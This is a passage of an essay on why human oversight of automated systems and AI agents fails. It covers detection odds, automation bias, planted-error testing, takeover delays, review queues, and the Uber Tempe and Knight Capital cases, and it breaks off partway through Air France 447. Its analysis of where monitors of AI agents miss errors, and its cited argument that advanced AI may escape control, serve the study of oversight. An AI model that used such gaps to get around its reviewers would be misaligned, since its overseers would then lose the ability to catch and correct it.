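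### What happens as the machine improves

Some of this is a sensible reaction to the odds. When nearly every action is good, a slightly odd-looking one is probably good too, so a careful overseer should want stronger evidence before stopping it. Signal detection theory gives the best place for the criterion. The overseer should stop an action when the evidence is more likely to come from an error than from a good action by a factor of at least

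(1 − p)/p × C/H

As before, p is the machine's error rate, C the loss from a false alarm and H the harm from a miss. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, this factor becomes about ten times as large.

The table applies the rule to an overseer with a d′ of 3.6, assuming that a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, if the machine errs once in 1,000 actions, the overseer's best policy misses 10% of errors and stops 1% of good actions.

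| Machine's error rate | Errors the overseer misses | Good actions the overseer stops | Harmful actions getting through per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 0.15% | 26 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.016% | 5 |

Each remaining error becomes harder to catch as the machine improves, even if the overseer never gets tired and weighs the costs perfectly. Total harm still falls, because the machine makes fewer errors. But a machine that is a hundred times as reliable reduces the harm only twentyfold, because the overseer now removes half of the errors instead of nine-tenths. A company that measured its reviewers on last year's model can't assume that they will catch the same share of this year's errors.

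The table is probably too optimistic, because it holds sensitivity constant. Developers tend to fix the obvious errors first, and the ones that remain may look much more like good work.

### Complacency

The table also assumes that the overseer keeps examining every action. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), tested whether people do. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They also had to notice when the system failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

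After about twenty minutes, people using a system of constant reliability detected roughly a third of its failures, against about four-fifths for people whose system's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures, but when they had other tasks, they moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it.

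This result is discouraging for the oversight of AI agents, because anyone who delegates work to an agent in order to do something else, like the researcher with the e-mail agent, is in the multiple-task condition. However, the experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it does not show by itself that people check a more reliable machine less. That conclusion also requires the evidence on rare targets, and some evidence that people stop checking a machine once they trust it.

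*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve regular users of AI. One checked the system's work at first, then decided that it was doing a good job and could be left alone. Others checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. Some knew they were checking less, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

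"Complacency" is a rather unfair word for some of this. It is reasonable to look less often at a gauge that has never been wrong, provided that missing a failure would do little harm. The machine's record shows how often it fails, but the damage from the next failure may be quite different in size from any recorded before.

### Following the machine's advice, or its silence

An overseer who does look may still accept the machine's output instead of examining the evidence herself, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students performed a simulated flight task, some with only the instruments and others with an added computerised aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The students knew that the instruments were always correct.

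When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. In these errors of omission, people take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Students also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong recommendations 65% of the time even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it. These figures cover only the events on which the aid failed, so they don't show whether it helped on the others. But an overseer is there to catch failures, and on those the students would have done far better without the aid.

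Expertise does not remove the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports automation bias in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with help from a supposed AI system, which suggested the wrong category for 12 of the last 40 images. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were much less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

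Dissanayake and colleagues ran a similar test with AI agents. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write small functions, such as one that added up a member's charges while treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. A third of the agent's solutions were correct, a third had a defect that failed an automatic check, and a third had a silent defect that passed the checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee a correct solution.

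The participants readily identified faulty work when a check failed, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, missing 61%. Rarity can't explain this, because two-thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asked its reviewers to flag only work they doubted would have let most of the missed defects through.

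Knowledge of the subject helped more than experience with the tool. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Success varied even more with the defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

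### When the pair does worse than the machine

A person and a machine together may do worse than the machine alone if the person follows wrong advice and also rejects some good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the largest comparison so far. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than people alone, so the AI usually helped the people more than they helped it.

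The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. Combinations also performed worse on decisions, such as classifying an image, and relatively well on creative tasks, such as writing a text. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the advantage there is less certain.

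A machine that is usually right is hard to improve on. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and a person corrects half of its errors, which adds 5 right answers in every 100. If the person also changes 6% of the machine's right answers to wrong ones, that removes 5.4, and the two together do slightly worse than the machine alone. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the person still corrects half of its errors, the person does more harm than good by spoiling more than about one right answer in 200.

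This calculation, like most of the experiments, treats every wrong answer as equally bad. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still be worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues' result is a better argument against asking people to improve an AI's routine decisions than against letting them block its dangerous ones. But it does mean that someone worse at the task than the machine should not be free to overrule it in every case.

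### Planting errors

In the flight simulation, people detected the machine's failures more than twice as often when its reliability varied. An organisation can get a similar effect without making its machine less reliable by planting errors among the real output.

Airports already use threat image projection systems, which insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and then display a message that the threat was artificial. The planted images make threats seem more common, give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and produce a score for each screener. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

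Laboratory experiments suggest that planting targets can work where most other remedies fail. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing misses of rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, with feedback after each picture. It also raised the number of false alarms, so the searchers may simply have become more willing to report a target, which signal detection theory calls relaxing their criterion.

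Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a better result. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in a series of pictures, one in ten of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra pictures with a known target, scattered among 250 real ones. Others saw the extra pictures in a single block of 50, half of them with a target. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra pictures, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

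The same researchers then found that when students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting helped mainly with the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the students' eyes went more readily to things that resembled the planted targets, but that the students did not inspect more of the picture or demand less evidence. Planted errors therefore make people better at finding the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, as one would expect of any detection method under Gilb's sixth law.

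Chen and Howe found less benefit when they compared planting targets with ordinary double reading, in which two people examine each image and a third settles disagreements. They replaced one of the two readers with many planted targets, which raised the apparent frequency of targets from 4% to 44% for about the same amount of work. In the experiment with the more realistic images, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe had hoped to proceed to a clinical trial but advised against one. However, they compared planting with a second reader, which is a more demanding standard than comparing it with nothing.

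Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 planted images. About 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Of the images of loose items in trays, 65% had such problems, compared with only 8% of the images of bags. Screeners at this airport found 88% of the planted threats, but some of them may have noticed that the image looked fake rather than recognized the threat.

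For an AI agent, the corresponding test would plant a harmful action in the stream that a person reviews. It would be most useful as a direct way to estimate reviewers' miss rate, which few organisations know. But reviewers may miss a larger share of the machine's own errors than of the planted ones, and calculating Ghanem's ratio of the two miss rates requires a separate, more careful search for the errors that got through.

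Raising vigilance in this way takes many more planted errors than measuring it does. In the stream of 10,000 actions a day with 10 harmful ones, bringing errors up to a tenth of what reviewers see would require about 1,100 planted ones. At thirty seconds each, these would add nine hours of work a day, which may be manageable for a team that already spends 83 hours a day on review.

### Judging before seeing the answer

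An obvious way to keep a person's judgement independent of the machine's is to ask for it before showing the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Among 199 participants, the three designs taken together reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than adding explanations did. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which may be why few products have them.

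Making a judgement before seeing a machine's advice does not always make people better at telling good advice from bad. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists AI readings of X-ray images. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's reading agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Committing to an answer also made them more attached to it, so they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

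Forming a judgment before seeing the machine's answer also takes a lot of work. A radiologist can read an image before seeing the AI's reading, because reading images is already the radiologist's job. But to judge an AI agent's program this way, the overseer would have to write the program first, which would leave little point in having the agent. A variant that takes less work is to write down in advance what a correct result must do, for instance how the billing function should treat a refund, and test the agent's work against that. These two experiments did not test that variant.

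### Training, accountability and motivation

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that practice alone does not overcome complacency. What people experience in training may matter more than what trainers tell them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), an experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some people see the aid fail during training, and these people afterwards checked its recommendations more thoroughly. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals kept some of their advantage when the signals became rare.

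One bad experience may not be enough to keep people alert, though. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true drop may be much smaller. Systematic feedback seems more promising. After participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that improvement, because the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

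Making people answerable for their results also helps. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission. The effect depends on what people are answerable for, and productivity targets make them answerable for speed.

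Greater effort seems to improve detection in general more than it narrows the gap between rare and common targets. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video-recording the searchers improved their overall detection but left that gap unchanged. Paying people more for finding certain targets has a measurable effect, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* the frequency of a target influenced people more strongly than the reward for finding it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation from the task itself narrowed the gap. An airport can perhaps encourage that kind of motivation in its screeners more easily than a software company can in its users.

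Simply making people wait does not work well either. In visual search, the effect persisted when people were forced to wait, and also when they were shown which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. With the coding agent, people who resolved a silent defect spent longer on the task than people who missed it, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. But they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, probably because they were reading the code or thinking about cases in which it might fail. An overseer can do this only if she has enough time before the machine's action takes effect.

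## Acting in time: when the system is faster than the person

To stop an error in time, an overseer has to fit her whole response into the time budget, which starts at the first detectable sign of the error:

detection + understanding + decision + action + effect < time budget

Effect is the time between the intervention and its result, and even a very skilled overseer cannot shorten it. For example, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about two seconds to stop under full braking.

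The researcher with the e-mail agent has one minute to stop each reply, because replies wait that long in the outbox. If she takes 25 seconds to reach the letter to the journalist, 20 to see what is wrong with it, 10 to decide to stop it and 5 to find the button, the letter has already gone. Saving a few seconds on any of these steps would have been enough. Holding replies for two minutes would also have worked, and is probably easier than making the researcher faster. A car maker has a harder job, because giving the driver more time requires detecting trouble earlier, for instance through longer-range sensors or messages from other vehicles.

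### Takeover times on the road

The most extensive measurements come from automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Takeover time runs from the critical event, or from the car's request that the driver take over, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It therefore covers the driver's response but not the time that response needs to take effect. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

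Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. In one experiment, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds to take over. A slow takeover can be a careful one, since drivers with time to spare may first check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

A fast takeover isn't necessarily safe. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, shorter takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering and with moderately more crashes. Urgent situations might explain both the haste and the crashes, but the two analyses have conflicting results on whether urgency shortens takeovers. Zhang and colleagues found that it does, while in the 51-study review urgent requests were associated with takeovers 37% longer.

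Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments. Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.3 seconds to takeover time. Drivers took over 1.4 seconds faster when they could hear or feel the request than when it was purely visual, although few studies tested this. Age had no clear effect. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. This makes the results harder to apply, because most of the experiments tested people repeatedly, while a real overseer may face her first emergency after years of uneventful watching.

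An average is also a poor measure of safety, which depends on the slowest responses. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to take over at a simulated 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers were sometimes monitoring the system and sometimes reading a newspaper. Their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They were slower and varied more when they were reading.

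To see why the spread matters, suppose that drivers have seven seconds to take over and that their times follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve stretched toward long times. With one warning signal, they take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second. With another, they take 2.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Drivers are faster on average with the second signal, but 3.5% of them miss the deadline, compared with 0.3% with the first.

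Published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that a driver who never reacts has no takeover time and so drops out of the mean. They add that accidents may come from extremes beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver who is asleep. An experiment with 20 participants can't measure such a percentile. Data from real roads help only if researchers publish more than averages. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions (2025)* cites 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most of the literature still reports means, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving (2026)*.

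Earlier reviews suggested that anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that ten seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any safe figure from their data. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition (2025)* argues against a fixed figure, because the time people need varies so much with the driver and the traffic, and proposes that the car adjust the time allowed to suit both. That works for a motorway exit, which the car can announce as early as necessary, but not for a hazard that the car detects late. Standards for process plants are stricter and set a minimum time below which designers should not count on an operator at all.

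### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and the operator in the driver's seat was the last safeguard against its errors. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

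| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
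| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The system took 4.4 of its 5.6 seconds to register an emergency. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she got no signal that it had begun. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an instant reaction to stop the car. The shortest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found was more than three times as long.

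The operator could therefore have prevented the crash only if she herself had seen the pedestrian. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and the car needed about two seconds to stop. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of the road straightening. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

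That seems right, but the margin was small. In the studies without a takeover request that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers took an average of 2.40 seconds to take control. But Uber's rules required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake, which would have saved some time.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and describes it as a typical effect of automation complacency. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Gilb thought designers were responsible for foreseeing the worst case, so he would probably have listed Uber's failures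 first.

Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the operators had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at the operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which did not depend on anyone's attention, because its radar might interfere with the test system's. When a British research organisation re-enacted the crash with a dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed the frequency of its own radar so that both systems could run together.

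### Errors that grow while the overseer responds

Stopping a car takes one intervention. Other errors need continuous correction, such as a temperature that keeps rising or an aircraft that drifts off its course faster the further it has drifted. For these, control theory sets a limit on how slow the overseer can be. Let x be the size of the error, a the rate at which it grows, k the strength of the correction and τ the total delay between a change in the error and the effect of the response. The simplest model is

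dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

The first term is the growth, and the second is a correction proportional to the error τ seconds ago. The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so k must be greater than a. But if k is too large, the overseer keeps correcting after the error has disappeared and creates a bigger error in the opposite direction. Most people have done this with a shower that responds slowly to the tap.

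At the borderline between control and overcorrection, the error swings back and forth by a constant amount with some frequency ω. Putting such a swing into the equation gives a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ), and dividing the second by the first gives

tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(aτ)

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is larger than the angle in radians, so the left side is greater than 1 and a solution exists only if aτ is below 1. As aτ approaches 1, the range between too weak and too strong a correction shrinks to zero, and once aτ reaches 1, no strength of correction works.

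If an error doubles every 10 seconds, its growth rate a is 0.069 per second and the total delay must stay below 14.4 seconds. The practical limit is lower, because the overseer has less room to overcorrect as the delay grows. With a delay of 7.2 seconds, her correction can be up to 2.5 times the minimum strength. With a delay of 13 seconds, she loses control if she exceeds the minimum by more than 17%. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, at 25.7 seconds, could not control such an error, however good their judgement.

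An overseer who responds to how fast the error is growing, as well as to its size, can tolerate a somewhat longer delay. One who can stop the whole process isn't bound by this limit on delay, because she only has to act once, before the error does harm. If the error doubles every ten seconds and does harm at 64 times the size at which it first became detectable, she has a minute to stop it. A stop button is therefore much more useful to a slow overseer than controls for fine adjustment.

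### More cases than anyone can review

A machine can also outpace its overseer by producing too many actions, even if each one leaves enough time for a decision. Suppose the researcher needs 30 seconds to check a reply, so she can check 120 an hour, while her agent writes 150. If every reply needs her approval, the queue grows by 30 an hour and never levels off. After an eight-hour day, 240 replies are waiting. By the end of a five-day week there are 1,200, and a new reply has to wait ten working hours before she reaches it.

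It is worse if the replies are sent automatically after a minute, because then there is no visible queue. With a new reply every 24 seconds, the seventh is sent before she has finished reading it, less than four minutes into the day.

Matching her capacity to the average workload does not solve the problem, because work arrives unevenly. If replies come at random moments and each check takes exactly 30 seconds, the average wait before she starts reading is

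15 seconds × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of her time that she spends checking. When she is busy half the time, a reply waits 15 seconds on average. At 80% it waits 60 seconds, which is the whole budget, and at 90% it waits 135. A prompt overseer must therefore be idle for a good part of the day. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence on attention, since idle people start to daydream or look at their phones.

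An organisation without enough reviewers can slow the machine down or ask people to review faster, though people already tend to look less closely as requests pile up. Otherwise it must leave some actions unchecked. If reviewers check a random share s of the actions and miss a fraction m of the errors they look at, the overall miss rate is

1 − s(1 − m)

A researcher who checks 120 of 150 replies and misses 10% of the errors in those she checks will miss 28% of all errors. If she adds nine more agents, she can check only 8% of the replies and will miss about 93% of the errors. A random sample is still a good way to estimate how often the agents make errors, but it will rarely stop a particular bad reply. She could use her time better by having a program select the riskiest replies for her, but she would then never see an error that the program had rated as harmless.

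*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many AI agents interact. This failure is likely because an organisation can add a hundred agents in an afternoon but needs months to hire and train another reviewer.

### Can a slower mind regulate a faster one?

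A more general argument, that no amount of staffing will help, relies on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Variety means the number of different possible states or actions. Suppose that a machine can go wrong in 12 ways, that its overseer has 3 possible responses, and that any one response turns different faults into different outcomes. However well she chooses, at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes remain. To get the same good outcome every time, she would need 12 responses.

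A faster machine can produce more variety in the same time. One that chooses between two options ten times a second can produce any of 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) different sequences in five seconds. An overseer who makes one yes-or-no decision in that time has only two possible responses, which is too few if each sequence needs a different one.

But overseers seldom have to do that. The law assumes that different faults lead to different outcomes under the same response, and an off switch breaks this assumption, because one press turns all 2⁵⁰ sequences into the same outcome. An overseer can also usually accept any safe outcome, and millions of sequences may be safe. She can restrict the machine beforehand too, so that most of the harmful sequences are impossible. For example, an e-mail agent that can write only to colleagues can't send an unpublished result to a journalist, however fast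 it works.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes setting limits in advance as standard engineering practice. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers define its limits beforehand and a program enforces them. According to the paper, designers have to describe every relevant situation in which the limits must hold, which becomes impossible if the context changes or if nothing confines what the system may do. Live supervision may not fill the gap. Manheim and Homewood consider it meaningless for AI models that change the code of complex systems, because even the developers of such systems often don't understand what a change will do.

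*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) is more pessimistic and argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. It treats restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires as temporary measures at best against a superintelligence. The paper deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is completely controllable. Present systems lie somewhere between the two. For them, speed is a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of specifying dangerous actions in advance and of stopping the system from finding a way around the limits. Such limits can also block harmless actions. For example, an agent that can't write to journalists can't send them a harmless answer.

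### Knight Capital and the market access rule

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program sent faulty orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

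Knight used an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight's programmers had written new code for a trading programme that was about to start, and reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it had also moved the counter used to stop the function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. On that server the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that they had been filled.

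The first signs appeared at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them when they arrived, so nobody knew that they had about an hour and a half to act.

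After the market opened, there was practically no time to intervene. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and left Knight with some $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the trades would have passed that limit in less than a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order.

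Senior employees noticed the growing positions when the market opened but were slow to understand what was causing them. The account held positions from several sources, and the monitoring tool gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. They could have disconnected the router without finding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

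The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. These controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Knight's monitoring tool could not block orders, because it displayed only trades that had already taken place. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

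The rule had applied to Knight for over a year by then, and the firm had assessed itself and concluded that it complied. It had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. One control limited the price of orders, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 orders. An automatic limit is fast enough for a machine that trades 1,500 times a second, but it protects only against the errors that somebody has set it up to catch.

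The SEC also mentions that a simpler measure, having a second technician check the installation, could have prevented the losses. Such a check also depends on human reliability, but the installation began on 27 July, so the second technician would have had days to find the server the first one missed.

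## Taking over from automation in the cockpit

An automatic limit stops only the errors that somebody foresaw, and designers usually leave the rest to a person. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this tends to go wrong. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates everything possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not automate. Those are often the hardest tasks, and the operator has to do them when something has already failed. A designer who only partly applies Gilb's rule against depending on reliable people can therefore produce a system that depends on them in emergencies.

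Taking over requires skills that operators used to maintain by doing the job. Bainbridge observes that an experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. During a fault, that person also can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Operators also forget how the plant works if they don't use that knowledge. They need to know the plant's current state as well. Those who ran plants by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of operators who monitored automated plants relied on skills from years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

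A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, so the person monitoring it cannot check in real time whether it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, perhaps using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate for making the decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", which is a little too strong, because people can often recognise a terrible result without being able to produce a good one. For example, a passenger who cannot fly a plane could still tell if it were upside down.

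Some of Bainbridge's remedies are simple. Operators can control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automation should fail obviously, because a control system that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. Where stopping does little harm, the machine should shut itself down. If a failure does its damage within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, and thinks nobody should build the process if that is impossible and the harm would be unacceptable. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, however, so a person or an automatic system has to keep flying it.

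### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had once trained thoroughly in flying by instruments alone, but only two still sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer.

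The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. When they flew an arrival without either aid, they strayed from the assigned course in 1 case out of 48 and from the assigned altitude in 5. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they flew without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway with no significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach.

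These pilots' minds wandered more when the autopilot was on, although automation is supposed to free pilots to think about the flight. When the experimenters asked what they were thinking about, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind wandering statistically accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots.

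The experiment had 16 pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it can't show how much of the weakness came from automation. But it does indicate that a simulator session that tests only whether a pilot can hold the aircraft steady would miss most of the problem.

### What pilots catch in each other's work

Airlines also rely on the two pilots to check each other. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, measured how well this works on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crews on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from the prescribed procedures, however small.

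He recorded 899 deviations, or 15 per flight. The crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, only 18% of them. The rate was 35% for errors in operating the aircraft, 14% for deviations in using checklists and 6% for lapses in monitoring. When captains were monitoring, they caught 28% of the other pilot's deviations, while first officers in that role caught only 12%.

These figures are much worse than the miss rate of 10% to 20% that nuclear engineers assume for checking, but the two don't measure the same thing. Many of the deviations were trivial, including 140 late or missing announcements that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, where the autopilot would level off anyway. In the flights that Dismukes and Berman analysed for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect. Crews also had so many opportunities to deviate that they probably did so less than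 1% of the time. They were much better at catching some errors that mattered, and caught 32 of 62 wrong settings of the aircraft's systems.

A pilot may also notice a deviation and say nothing. A first officer who corrects every small lapse will make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so will discourage the first officer from speaking. Such silence, as distinct from inattention, probably explains part of the low catch rate.

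Sometimes several checks fail on the same error. In 2005 a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways took off from Cyprus with its cabin pressurisation set to manual. The crew missed the setting during their preparations and again on two checklists. They then mistook the cabin pressure warning for another with the same sound, and kept climbing until they passed out. All 121 people on board died. If three checks each missed 10% of errors independently, only one wrong setting in 1,000 would get through. But checks are not independent when the same two people make them and expect to find the switch in its usual position.

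### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The engines and controls were working, and the expected response was fairly simple: keep the nose angle and engine power at suitable fixed settings until the airspeed readings came back. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

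| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | At 35,000 feet, begins to roll right | The pilot in the right seat takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | Climbing, with its automatic protection against stalling gone | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
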